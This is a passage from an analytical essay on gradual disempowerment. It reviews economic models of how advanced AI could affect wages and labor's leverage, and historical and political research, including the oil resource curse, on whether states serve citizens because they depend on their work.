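Even an endless supply of human tasks may not protect wages if the economy depends on a resource in fixed supply, such as land, minerals or solar energy. Korinek and Suh add such a resource to the model. As capital grows, each extra machine has less of the resource to work with and earns less, until it is no longer worth building more. Capital then stops growing while automation continues, so wages eventually fall. In a simulation in which the fixed resource receives 10% of income and machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining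 tasks each year, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after about 25. Without the fixed resource, wages would have kept rising.

Automated research can instead raise wages. Once labor is no longer scarce, the wage equals overall productivity, so any discovery that makes the whole economy more productive also raises wages. Korinek and Suh find that if AI automates enough of both research and production, wages can take off along with output, even as the labor share keeps falling. They think fixed resources would probably limit this growth eventually too, but they do not include both fixed resources and automated research in one model, so the level of wages in the very long run remains undetermined.

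### Wages priced in computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes whether a job can be automated from whether automating it is worthwhile. He assumes that some finite amount of computing power ("compute") will eventually be able to do each kind of valuable work, and that the total supply of compute will grow without limit.

The first premise is about as strong as a claim about AI's capabilities can be. It covers physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines. It even covers therapy, because Restrepo thinks that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a system matched the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. But he doesn't assume that automation is cheap, and some jobs might take so much compute that hiring a person would still cost less.

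He then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work is work the economy needs more and more of to keep growing. If its supply stays fixed, its price rises without limit. His possible examples include energy, logistics, science and national security. *Supplementary* work can stay fixed in amount while the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive. Arts and crafts, hospitality and the work of judges might belong here.

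Restrepo derives from this that machines will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may be left to people alone. This happens because the supply of compute keeps growing and the supply of people does not. If only people ran power stations, the rest of the economy would outgrow the electricity supply, and the price of electricity would rise until it was worth using compute to run the stations, however much compute that took.

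Once that has happened, a worker is worth the compute they save. Suppose the compute needed to do an accountant's work for a year could otherwise produce goods worth $80,000. An employer will then pay the accountant at most $80,000. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because compute always has other uses. Supplementary work that only people still do pays less than it would cost to automate, since otherwise someone would automate it. Wages therefore have a ceiling that doesn't rise as the economy grows. Since output keeps growing with compute, labor's share of income tends toward zero.

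Restrepo's figures give an idea of how far away that is. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 in total. On those figures, the world's computers amount to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Even with the lowest estimate for the brain, computing capacity would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match 8 billion people, and at that point his formula would still allow labor up to half of all income. The share would fall sooner if AI could do human work with less compute than a brain uses. In the very long run, he cites a possible capacity of 10^54 operations a second, which would make the contribution of all human work negligible. But this result describes where the economy ends up and is of little use for predicting the next decade or two.

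Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn more in the AGI economy than they did before it. His proof imagines moving some workers to a zone without AGI, where they would work the old way and produce as much as they used to. If the rest of the economy paid them less than that, moving them would increase total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses everyone efficiently. So their pay must be at least as high as before.

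This is consistent with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model, where full automation with fixed capital takes the wage from 1.40 to 0.50, because the two results use different starting points. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy where people do everything without compute, and the model has no other kind of capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage with no automation is also 0.50, the same as after full automation. Their workers start at 1.40 because they already work with a great many machines. Today's workers do too, so Restrepo's proof does not guarantee that wages after AGI would be higher than wages now.

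He also notes that the proof works only if labor and compute are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. He expects this to matter less than it might, because AGI could help increase the supply of both. By contrast, Duvenaud's account of how people might end up in absolute poverty depends on machines eventually outbidding them for land or energy.

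Pay could change gradually or suddenly during the transition to this economy. If AI can already do a job but computing capacity is scarce, pay in each occupation changes gradually as firms build more data centers. If computing capacity is plentiful but a better algorithm is needed, pay in an occupation drops suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that kept its workers scarce. In the second case, the transition could look gradual in national statistics even though workers in one occupation after another suddenly lose income.

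### Weak links

Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) reach a very different conclusion about the labor share in their preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They compare production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, making machines infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that account for a third of GDP would raise total output by less than a fifth, because everything else would hold production back. That figure depends heavily on the elasticity, and at 0.75 output would more than triple.

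Jones and Tonetti's model differs from the others mainly in that machines keep improving at tasks they have already taken over, whereas in Korinek and Suh's basic model a unit of capital never gets better at a task after taking it over. This improvement makes the goods machines produce more plentiful and cheaper. Because cheap goods cannot easily replace scarce ones, the economy spends a shrinking share of its income on what machines make. Labor can therefore regain part of national income even as it does fewer tasks.

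They simulate three possible futures. If machines eventually do everything, capital ends up with all income and growth explodes. If machines never manage the last 3% of tasks, labor's share of income rises to 100% and growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the third future, the tasks left to humans shrink toward zero but never reach it, and capital's share stays near its present level.

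So workers may receive nearly all income if machines do 97% of tasks, but nearly none if machines do 100%. If Jones and Tonetti's simulation based on the history of American business is right, growth figures will not show which of the three futures we are in until about 2100. In a faster version, where machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, full automation produces explosive growth by around 2060.

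The timing, though not the logic of weak links, depends on how much faster machines improve than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, task by task, machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster. They based this on what ChatGPT's Deep Research tool told them about which tasks machines took over in each decade, an approach they call "heroic". If automation actually went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum falls to 0.1 points.

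*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth between other economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, which delays the largest gains. For gradual disempowerment, a long delay would mean that the economy needs people for many more years.

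But a high labor share would not necessarily protect most people. In Jones and Tonetti's model, any worker can move to the tasks that machines haven't mastered. Korinek and Suh consider what happens if some people can handle more complex tasks than others. If some tasks always remain too complex for machines, a shrinking minority earns ever more, and everyone else earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work. The national labor share could then stay high even though most people's work had become nearly worthless.

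### What workers could withhold

A low labor share can understate people's leverage. Wages reflect what one more worker adds to output, while leverage depends on what people could withhold if many of them stopped work at the same time. The two can differ greatly.

In the table above, the wage and the labor share are the same at 82% automation as at 100%. But if 90% of workers went on strike, Korinek and Suh's formulas imply that output would fall by about 62% in the partly automated economy, because it still has tasks that only people can do, and by about 16% in the fully automated one. If every worker stopped, the partly automated economy would produce nothing, while the fully automated one would lose only the 18% of output that went to labor.

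A strike on that scale would be very hard to organize, especially among people whose wages had just fallen by two-thirds. But the comparison shows that workers can lose most of their income well before the economy can run without them. Restrepo's title refers to the later stage. He writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in the AGI economy "we would not be missed".

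## Work that might stay human

In Restrepo's AGI economy, people still work, although the economy would lose little if they stopped. Other economists also expect some human work to survive very capable AI, for reasons ranging from comparative advantage to demand for live music. This work could weaken the gradual disempowerment argument by giving people income or leverage, but many jobs, such as therapy, would provide only income.

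### Comparative advantage

David Ricardo developed the theory of comparative advantage to explain trade between countries. It is also the standard reason for hiring someone who is worse at everything. Noah Smith, who writes about economics at Noahpinion, stresses that every person and every AI always has a comparative advantage at something.

Suppose a server and a person can each spend an hour on bookkeeping or on drug research:

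| | Bookkeeping | Drug research |
|---|---|---|
| Server | 10 sets of accounts | worth $1,000 |
| Person | 1 set of accounts | worth $10 |

Suppose a person can produce either one set of accounts or $10 worth of research in an hour. A server is 10 times better at bookkeeping and 100 times better at research, so each set of accounts it produces costs $100 in lost research, compared with $10 for the person. As long as there are too few servers to do everything worth doing, their owner gains by paying a person up to $100 an hour to keep the accounts.

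Now suppose companies build so many data centers that an extra hour of a server's research is worth only $20. An hour of the person's research is then worth 20 cents. The person still has a comparative advantage in bookkeeping, because the server is still 10 times better at bookkeeping and 100 times better at research. But a set of accounts now costs the server's owner only $2 in lost research, so nobody will pay the bookkeeper more than $2 an hour. Comparative advantage determines which job the person is better off doing, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to live on.

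Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, relies on comparative advantage and on two arguments from history. The first is that workers have received 50–60% of income for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost all the tasks that people did in 1800. He attributes this to several forces that offset the loss of old tasks. Automation makes goods cheaper, which leaves people with money to spend on other things, and it encourages investment, which gives each worker more equipment. Some automation replaces older machines instead of people, as when tractors replaced horse-drawn plows. When workers have less to do, inventors also have more reason to find new uses for their labor.

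His second argument is that something like AGI has already happened. Population growth, cities and better communications have forced the least skilled workers to compete with tens or hundreds of millions of people who are better than them at every job. Their incomes rose anyway, because they could specialize and trade with their more able competitors.

The historical record is less settled than Tabarrok suggests. He attributes the apparent fall in the labor share since the 1990s to a failure to count benefits such as health insurance, but *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) cites research that found a fall in most countries. The comparison with human competitors also leaves out their cost. A brilliant engineer takes decades to raise and needs food and housing, so hiring one has never cost less than keeping a laborer alive. Another copy of an AI costs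 only as much as the computing power it runs on.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers of Tabarrok's essay raised a similar objection. One pointed out that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough pay to eat, and asked why there are fewer horses than there used to be. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage at something after the tractor arrived, but their work no longer covered the cost of their feed. Korinek and Juelfs call labor "economically redundant" when the machines that can replace it cost less than a person needs to survive.

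Tabarrok's answer, quoted by another reader, is that engines were close substitutes for horses but AI is not a close substitute for people. He adds that people can use new technology to become more productive, and that they own the AI and will spend the profits on things other people make. He acknowledged that this is "not a mathematical deduction". The first part of his answer contradicts the capability premise. The last part depends on who owns the AI, because workers who own none of it need the owners to want something from them.

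### Why AI would not leave a field to people

Restrepo's power-station example shows why comparative advantage would not permanently reserve any bottleneck work for people. If bookkeeping were a bottleneck, its price would likewise rise until it was profitable to move some servers from research to bookkeeping.

Restrepo adds that Ricardo's theory never required both sides to specialize. In the original example, with two countries and two goods, at least one country specializes. If one country is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. AI corresponds to the large country when computing power is abundant.

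Once servers can do both research and bookkeeping, a strike by bookkeepers does limited damage because employers can move servers over from research. This costs employers $100 per set of accounts in the first version of the example and $2 in the second. A bookkeeper can't earn more than that per set, so cheaper computing reduces both bookkeepers' income and their leverage.

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) examines whether computing power stays scarce enough to support wages. Garicano's model contains a stock of problems worth solving, a supply of computing power, and AI that can solve a certain fraction of the problems. Who earns the income depends on what is scarce and on whether AI can work without a person. The last column of this table is an inference from his results.

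| Situation | Who earns the income | What workers could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| More problems than computing power | Owners of computing power, and workers for the computing they save | Some output, since spare computing power is limited |
| More computing power than problems, and AI works alone | Mostly owners of the problems, such as firms with customers to serve | Little, except for experts who know more than the AI |
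| More computing power than problems, and every job needs a person | Workers | Everything |

In the last case, everyone works with free and very capable AI, so expertise adds little and pay becomes more equal, but all income goes to labor. Garicano's example is radiology. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI was beating them on some tests. When Garicano wrote in September 2025, demand and pay for radiologists were at record highs. He attributed this to the variety of real cases and to legal liability.

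AI could therefore be better than nearly everyone at solving problems and still leave workers with all the income, if each job required just one human act. The gradual disempowerment argument requires AI to do excellent work without any human involvement.

Garicano thinks that businesses could prevent a glut of computing power by finding more for it to do. Suppose AI solves 80% of the problems it attempts and each solution is worth $100, so a problem is worth $80 on average. Somebody first has to prepare each problem for AI by specifying the job, supplying the data and arranging to check the result. If this costs $30 per problem, firms keep preparing problems until computing power is scarce again and its owners earn the remaining $50. If it costs $90, nobody prepares any, and the owners of spare servers earn nothing from them. He concludes that people would be replaced as horses were only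 if AI worked alone, computing power exceeded what the available problems required, and new problems cost too much to prepare, all at once. This is a good reason to doubt that wages would fall to zero, but they could still be too low to live on.

### Work that people want people to do

The economist Daniel Susskind argues that three limits on automation would remain even if machines could do every economically useful task better than people. The first, the *general equilibrium limit*, is based on comparative advantage. *Preference limits* apply when customers would rather have a person do the work, and *moral limits* apply when people believe that a person ought to do it.

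He gives three kinds of reasons for the preferences. Some are aesthetic. For example, part of the pleasure of a Mahler symphony is knowing that someone felt what it expresses. Others concern achievement. Few people would care as much about a robot race as about an Olympic final, and by the end of 2022 chess was more popular than at any time since the 1972 world championship, even though computers had been far better than any human for years.

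The third kind concerns empathy, where Susskind thinks many professionals overestimate how safe they are. Many accounting clients only wanted their taxes done and were happy to switch to software, even if their accountants valued the personal touch. He separates understanding what someone feels, which machines can already do well, from feeling it with them, which he thinks a machine could do only if it were conscious. A dying patient or a parishioner talking to a priest may want someone who shares their feelings.

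Moral limits include rules that a human judge must pass sentence or that a human must decide whether to fire a weapon. Susskind thinks the strength of these limits depends on the reason for them. If people want a human judge because human judges reach fairer verdicts, that reason disappears once machines reach fairer ones. But if people believe that only a fellow human has the right to condemn someone, better machines don't weaken the argument, though people may find it harder to hold to that belief.

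Customers' preference for human work could support wages more than comparative advantage does. Restrepo's ceiling on pay depends on his assumption that enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch. But no amount of computing power can turn a recording into a live performance by a person, and if audiences want the live performance, the performer's pay can rise with their income. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output and pays 60 of them to workers. Output then grows a hundredfold, to 10,000, and machines do everything except the work that customers want from people. If customers spend only 2% of all income on such work, workers receive 200 units, more than three times what they had before, even though their share of output has fallen from 60% to 2%.

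The Chicago economist Alex Imas predicts in *What will be scarce?* that workers will move into a "relational sector", just as 40% of the American workforce once moved off the farms. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026 that this sector consists of goods and services whose value comes partly from human involvement.

Imas's evidence includes experiments that Fortune (2026) described. In work with Kristof Madarasz, he found that people would pay roughly twice as much for an identical good once they learned that some others, picked at random, would not be allowed to buy it. In a follow-up with Graelin Mandel, this premium was much smaller if AI had helped make the product, because people assumed that anyone could make more of it. The experiments are good evidence that people care about exclusivity and how a thing was made, but much weaker evidence that human-made goods could employ most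 of a workforce, because that depends on how much people with money choose to spend on them.

Buyers who prefer human service workers also need to be able to tell them from machines. Korinek and Juelfs think advances in robotics could make this hard. A robot priest might even make deliberate mistakes to pass as human.

### Jobs that society reserves for people

Korinek and Juelfs call jobs "nostalgic" when they go to people only because they are human, even though machines could do them better and more cheaply. Korinek and Suh ask what would happen if a government reserved enough work for humans that wages grew as fast as possible.

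They answer that the government should slow automation without stopping it, so that investment in capital can keep up. With the numbers they use elsewhere in the paper, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. In their simulation, the government leaves automation alone for 14 years, then restrains it just before it would destroy the value of labor. Wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but the loss eventually reaches almost 100% of what the economy could have produced.

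The cost is so high because production can't do without the reserved tasks. Reserving only the work of priests would cost far less, but a strike by priests would not stop production. People have the most leverage in jobs where refusing to work does the most damage, and those jobs also tend to be the most expensive to keep human. Every year, companies and governments would have more to gain from ending the policy. Workers would need enough political influence to defend it, even though the policy was meant to secure their influence.

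Korinek and Juelfs would phase out work as machines produce more, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs, and support everyone with an unconditional basic income. They don't regard keeping people at work as a goal in itself. They acknowledge that work may contribute to political stability, but guess that society could eventually find better ways to secure that stability. Under their proposal, people would still have an income but could no longer gain leverage by withholding their work.

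### The dispute over jobs in 2026

In February 2026, the writer David Oks published an essay arguing that ordinary people don't have to worry about losing their jobs to AI. In its central passage, which Daigle quotes in *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job*, Oks wrote that even if AI were better at every task, it would make sense to combine it with people as long as the combination produced more than AI alone. He also argued that human inefficiency slows the spread of AI through organizations, that cheaper services will lead people to buy far more of them, and that societies always use their surplus to invent new jobs.

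A gradual disempowerment researcher who writes as claywren replied the next day in *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*. Claywren accepted much of what Oks wrote about production but denied that it supports his reassuring conclusion, because people could keep a comparative advantage in a handful of tasks and still earn only a fraction of their present wages. On this view, the important questions are how many jobs there are, what they pay, how much bargaining power they give workers and who owns the AI.

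Claywren thought the point about slow organizations was Oks's strongest, and expected it to hold for 2026–2029 but to be considerably weaker for 2030–2034, partly because new firms built around AI would not have the old firms' habits. Claywren used video as an example in responding to the point about demand. The American film and video industry employs about 430,000 people. If one person can produce a polished commercial that used to require a director, a camera operator and an editor, the world may get vastly more video without needing as many people to make it. Similarly, when manufacturing moved to China, total output grew, but many American factory workers never recovered what they had lost.

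A commenter on the reply noticed that both writers were using "comparative advantage" loosely. Oks's test is whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. Under Ricardo's theory, people can have work even if AI is better at it, as long as the AI's time has better uses. After losing to a computer in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a machine, which for a time could beat a machine playing alone. Susskind doubts that the human now adds anything to such a team. If other work follows the same pattern, Oks's reason for optimism will no longer hold once AI is good enough. Ricardo's argument will still hold, but it doesn't guarantee a decent wage.

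The wider debate has similar divisions. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) sorts participants into three loose camps. The *alarmed*, such as Korinek and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor within about a decade. The *patient*, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect changes to take several decades because AI is unreliable and organizations adapt slowly. The *excited* expect AI to create more work than it destroys. Some, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, trust the market to do this, while the economist David Autor considers it possible if society uses AI well.

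Tawil traces the disagreement to how quickly AI will improve and spread, and how many new jobs it will create. The patient camp's view of AI's pace is compatible with gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. Tawil notes that the patient camp might be right for years, until a research breakthrough suddenly proved one of the other camps right.

The excited camp challenges the argument more directly, but part of its case depends on AI remaining limited. One of its main arguments is that AI will take over the routine parts of a job and raise the value of the parts that only people can do. This fails if AI can do those parts too. Its stronger argument is that if AI makes people richer, they may spend more on restaurants, therapists, trainers and handmade goods. The alarmed reply that the gains may go to AI companies and their business customers, who could spend them on more automation.

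### Paid but not powerful

Most people might still find well-paid work serving, entertaining or comforting others. Ben Garfinkel considered this possibility in the discussion of his essay arguing that automation could undermine democracy. He agreed that people might prefer human athletes, therapists and religious leaders, and that hiring people could become a way to show off wealth, like buying rare paintings. This would keep the labor share above zero, though he would be surprised if it kept most people employed. Even if it did, he thought there would still be reason to worry about democracy if machines ran the army and the police and made nearly all physical goods.

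Garfinkel also drew an analogy he called more ominous. Elites in many parts of the world kept slaves as a luxury and a mark of status, and he suggested that free workers might one day play a similar role. The comparison is extreme, but it shows that powerful people can value someone's presence highly without giving that person any power over them.

Some of the jobs that Susskind's moral limits protect would give workers leverage over their rulers. If a human has to decide whether to fire a weapon, soldiers can refuse to shoot at a crowd. A country that automated everything except its soldiers and police officers would have very few jobs, but its rulers would depend on people more than they would if machines did the policing and everyone worked in theaters and restaurants. As with the power grid's technicians, however, that leverage would belong to the people in those jobs and not to the public.

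## Does needing people make institutions serve them?

AI that could do every job would take away people's influence only if that influence rested on their work. The dependence premise is the claim that it largely does. In the summary of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues write that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests "only because" they needed human participation. In the chapter on states, they make the weaker claim that human involvement accounts for "the majority of alignment". The need for people could also be just one of several causes, in which case AI would do less damage by removing it.

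### Soldiers, taxpayers and voters

The historical case for the premise begins with war. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly described how rulers spent centuries trying to get soldiers, food and money from unwilling populations. Seizing everything by force was expensive and caused revolts, so rulers bargained. They let assemblies approve taxes, opened courts to complaints and, much later, granted pensions and votes. As mass conscript armies replaced hired bands, rulers had to bargain with more of the population.

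Margaret Levi, a political scientist, explained in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) why taxes in particular give people leverage over their rulers. No government can watch every taxpayer, so it relies on what Levi called "quasi-voluntary compliance". People pay partly because cheats risk punishment, but also because they expect the government to keep its promises and their neighbors to pay too. A ruler who breaks promises has to spend more on enforcement and ends up with less money. Levi thought this helped explain why English kings, who had to win Parliament's consent, came to tax their subjects more effectively than French kings did.

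If machines took over the fighting and the earning, these bargains might no longer hold. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) predicts that democracy will probably recede within the next several centuries. He notes that states have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all were dictatorships until the last two hundred. To explain the change, he draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Where wealth consists of land, the rich have reason to fear voters, who can divide up an estate without ruining it. Factory owners have less to fear, because a car factory is harder to divide, they can threaten to build the next one abroad, and public schools supply them with skilled staff. Industry also makes it riskier to refuse people the vote, because workers crowd into cities, serve in mass armies and can halt long supply chains.

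Full automation would undo most of this. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, and machines could suppress protests. Owners would gain nothing from an educated public and would have more to fear from elections, because a large class living on welfare payments might vote to redistribute the owners' wealth. Garfinkel pictures democracy as flourishing in the period between industrialization and automation. He gives roughly 4-in-5 odds that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies. He admits that theories of this kind are hard to confirm. The historical record is also an uncertain guide, since some trends reverse after two centuries, as witch-hunting did in Europe, while others, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, last far longer.

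*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about money. In an essay with the same title, Drago writes that powerful people and organizations look after the public because the public earns them money. A government builds schools if education will multiply its people's earnings, and a company offers family leave if that attracts better staff. Once AI earns the money, they no longer have that reason to look after the public. The name comes from the *resource curse*, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to end up poor, violent or badly governed.

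Needing people clearly isn't enough to keep a country democratic. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on automation and democracy, cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023. All of them still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. But the data don't show whether countries would become even more autocratic without that need.

### States that live on oil

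Oil is the closest thing to a test, because it lets some states raise most of their money without their citizens' work. The Belfer Center (2026) calls such income a *rent* if it comes from abroad, takes little work to generate, and goes mainly to the government.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, sorted other researchers' explanations of how rents might help an autocrat. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so fewer people demand a say in how it spends them. It can buy support with public jobs and subsidies, and stop business groups or civic associations from becoming strong enough to oppose it. It can pay for larger security forces. And a country can get rich from oil without moving its people into the schools and skilled jobs that tend to make them better at organizing.

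Ross tested the link on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, scoring how democratic each was from 0 to 10. He allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and how democratic the country had been five years earlier. By his estimate, a country as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the dependence premise well, since farming employs far more people than oil drilling for the same income.

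Ross's evidence that taxes explain the link was weaker. When he controlled for the share of government revenue that came from ordinary taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by only 17%, and the link between taxes and democracy faded within two or three years. He also quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who thought that heavy taxes in the region had provoked revolts but no pressure for democracy. Saudi Arabia introduced a value-added tax in 2018 and tripled it in 2020 without granting national elections, but that isn't a clean test, because by one measure the Belfer Center finds the kingdom more reliant on oil than in 2016.

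Ross mentioned a more serious problem in a footnote. When he compared each country with itself at other times, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. This comparison removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its colonial past, that might have caused both its reliance on oil and its dictatorship.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used comparisons of this kind, with data going back to 1800, and found no evidence of a resource curse. Of 53 countries that depended on oil or minerals, they counted only eight that the resources might have made less democratic.

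Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it, and about five times as often when only larger producers counted as oil countries. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry and took profits that foreign companies had kept. Oil production seems to have had little effect on politics until governments received those profits.

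If oil money frees rulers from depending on their citizens, losing it should make them more responsive. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Thirty-three were more democratic ten years after the peak, which is weak evidence by itself because democracy was spreading in most of the world for much of the period. But after 15 years the countries had also gained about 9 percentage points on a democracy index relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell after the peak, and protests for democracy became more common. The countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

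Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that researchers have mistaken one region's history for a general law, and that the curse, if it exists, is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin American oil producers became democratic after the early 1980s, and Indonesia and Mexico, both major producers, ended long dictatorships. Even in the Gulf, Smith and Waldner suspect survivorship bias, which arises when a sample contains only the cases that lasted. When they correct for this in the small Gulf principalities, they no longer find a curse.

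Part of the disagreement may come from treating all oil as equally profitable. In *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, Brooks and Kurtz (2022) used data on more than 3,800 oil fields to estimate how hard the oil was to produce. Highly profitable oil that was cheap to extract was associated with less democratic government, but oil that was difficult to extract was not.

These studies make it fairly likely that easy money has helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s, at least in some places. They provide much less evidence that it destroys established democracies, which most readers of the gradual disempowerment argument have in mind. Brooks and Kurtz mention several researchers who think resource wealth stabilizes whatever kind of government a country already has. If those researchers are right, AI revenue could even help a democracy survive.

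### Norway

Norway had parliamentary government from 1884 and gave women the vote in 1913, more than half a century before it struck oil in 1969. Norway's oil fund manages about $2 trillion, or roughly $340,000 per Norwegian, according to Bloomberg's *Can a Country Be Too Rich?* (2025). Ross's figures for 1995 put fuel exports at 13.5% of GDP in Norway and 15% in Syria, so the amount of oil can't explain why one was a democracy and the other a dictatorship. Kurtz and Brooks find that North Sea oil turned neither Norway nor Britain into a rentier state, and they praise Norway's public institutions for managing the money with the future in mind.

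Drago lists Norway as a rentier state alongside Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and Oman, but Norway still needs its people. Most Norwegian adults work, their taxes pay for much of what the government spends, and a budget rule limits withdrawals from the country's oil fund to about 3% of its value in a typical year. Norway shows that a democracy can absorb a huge oil income, but no country has tested what would happen to a democracy whose government needed hardly anyone.

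A state funded by AI might meet only one of the Belfer Center's three conditions, that the income takes little work to produce. Much of the money would come from customers at home, and it would go to companies first. Companies kept most of the oil profits before the 1970s, and Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence of an oil curse in that period. A government that relied on taxing a few AI companies would still depend on someone, but it would have more reason to please those companies than to please the public.

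In another way, the comparison with oil understates the danger from AI. Oil money pays soldiers, clerks and police officers but can't do their jobs, so even an absolute monarch needs thousands of people to follow orders. AI might both generate the money and follow the orders.

The rentier comparison is also weak evidence about living standards. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a 2026 position paper, describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in "abject poverty". That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent heavily on public jobs, subsidies and services. Citizens of the Gulf monarchies have little say in who governs them but live far above subsistence, so their situation is closer to relative than absolute disempowerment.

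### When need leads to force

Needing someone's labor can also be a reason to stop them from leaving. The economist Evsey Domar explained how in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970). When there is plenty of free land, peasants who can farm their own plots won't work for a landowner for less than those plots would yield, and landowners competing for workers will bid wages up until they have nothing left for themselves. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do no work can't all exist together. The landowners can live off the peasants only if the state stops the peasants from moving.

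Domar's main example was Russia. As the country expanded in the sixteenth century, peasants left for the new land, and the nobles who served in the tsar's army lost the people who supported them. The government gradually restricted peasants' right to move, and the law code of 1649 completed their enserfment. The government needed both groups, but it depended more directly on the nobles, so it gave the nobles what they wanted at the peasants' expense. In Tilly's history, too, rulers in commercial regions bargained with merchants for money, while rulers in Russia, which had few rich towns, relied much more on force.

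England didn't fit the hypothesis, as Domar admitted. The Black Death killed a third or more of its people in the fourteenth century, which made labor scarce, and yet serfdom declined. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky built a model that allows for both outcomes. In simplified form, a worker accepts a job if

pay − cost of effort ≥ outside option − coercion

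The outside option is what the worker could get elsewhere, and coercion is whatever the employer does to make refusing worse, such as hiring guards to catch runaways. Suppose the outside option is worth 10 and the worker needs another 4 to make up for the effort, so the employer has to pay 14. If guards make refusing worse by 6, the employer only has to pay 8, and gains by hiring them if they cost less than 6.

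Scarce labor has two opposing effects in this model. It raises the price of what workers produce, so employers gain more by forcing them to work hard, which is Domar's effect. But it can also give workers better alternatives, for instance if nearby towns are short of people and will take in runaways. It costs more to force high effort from workers with good alternatives, so employers settle for less effort and have less reason to spend money on guards. Which effect is stronger depends on how much workers' alternatives improve.

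AI that produced nearly everything would reverse both effects. Employers would gain little by enslaving people or otherwise forcing them to work. But people would also have fewer other ways to earn a living, so anyone whose work was still useful would be easier to coerce.

The Gulf states show that a country can need people's labor and still treat them poorly. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work in private companies. Under the *kafala*, or sponsorship, system, a migrant's right to stay in the country traditionally depended on one employer, although both countries have loosened the rules. Migrants can't vote and receive far less from the state than citizens do, even though the economy relies much more on migrant labor. The economy depends on builders as a group, but an employer can usually send home one who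 complains and recruit another, and the law makes it very hard for all of them to stop work together.

Kulveit and colleagues expect systems that fail to meet basic human needs to collapse eventually, but that can take a long time. Slavery lasted more than three centuries in the Americas. Slave owners had strong reasons to keep enslaved people alive and working, but little reason to give them what they wanted. Needing people can limit how badly rulers treat them, but the limit can still allow very bad treatment.

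### Why states built schools

Kulveit and colleagues present mass schooling as a benefit that states provided because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. One study they cite for this, Agustina Paglayan's *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), supports a rather different conclusion. Paglayan found that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary education after civil wars. The violence frightened national elites, who came to doubt that repression and concessions alone would keep order and hoped schools would teach children to obey.

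Paglayan also studied Chile, where the central government defeated a rebellion in 1859 and then expanded schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. She argues that the government did this to teach respect for authority, not as a concession to the rebels.

Her study supports the idea that states act on what they need from the public, if obedience counts as a need. It doesn't support the idea that they built schools to train workers or satisfy parents. If a government ran schools mainly to make people obedient, AI that could monitor or persuade people might serve that purpose instead, and children would lose an education that had benefited them in other ways.

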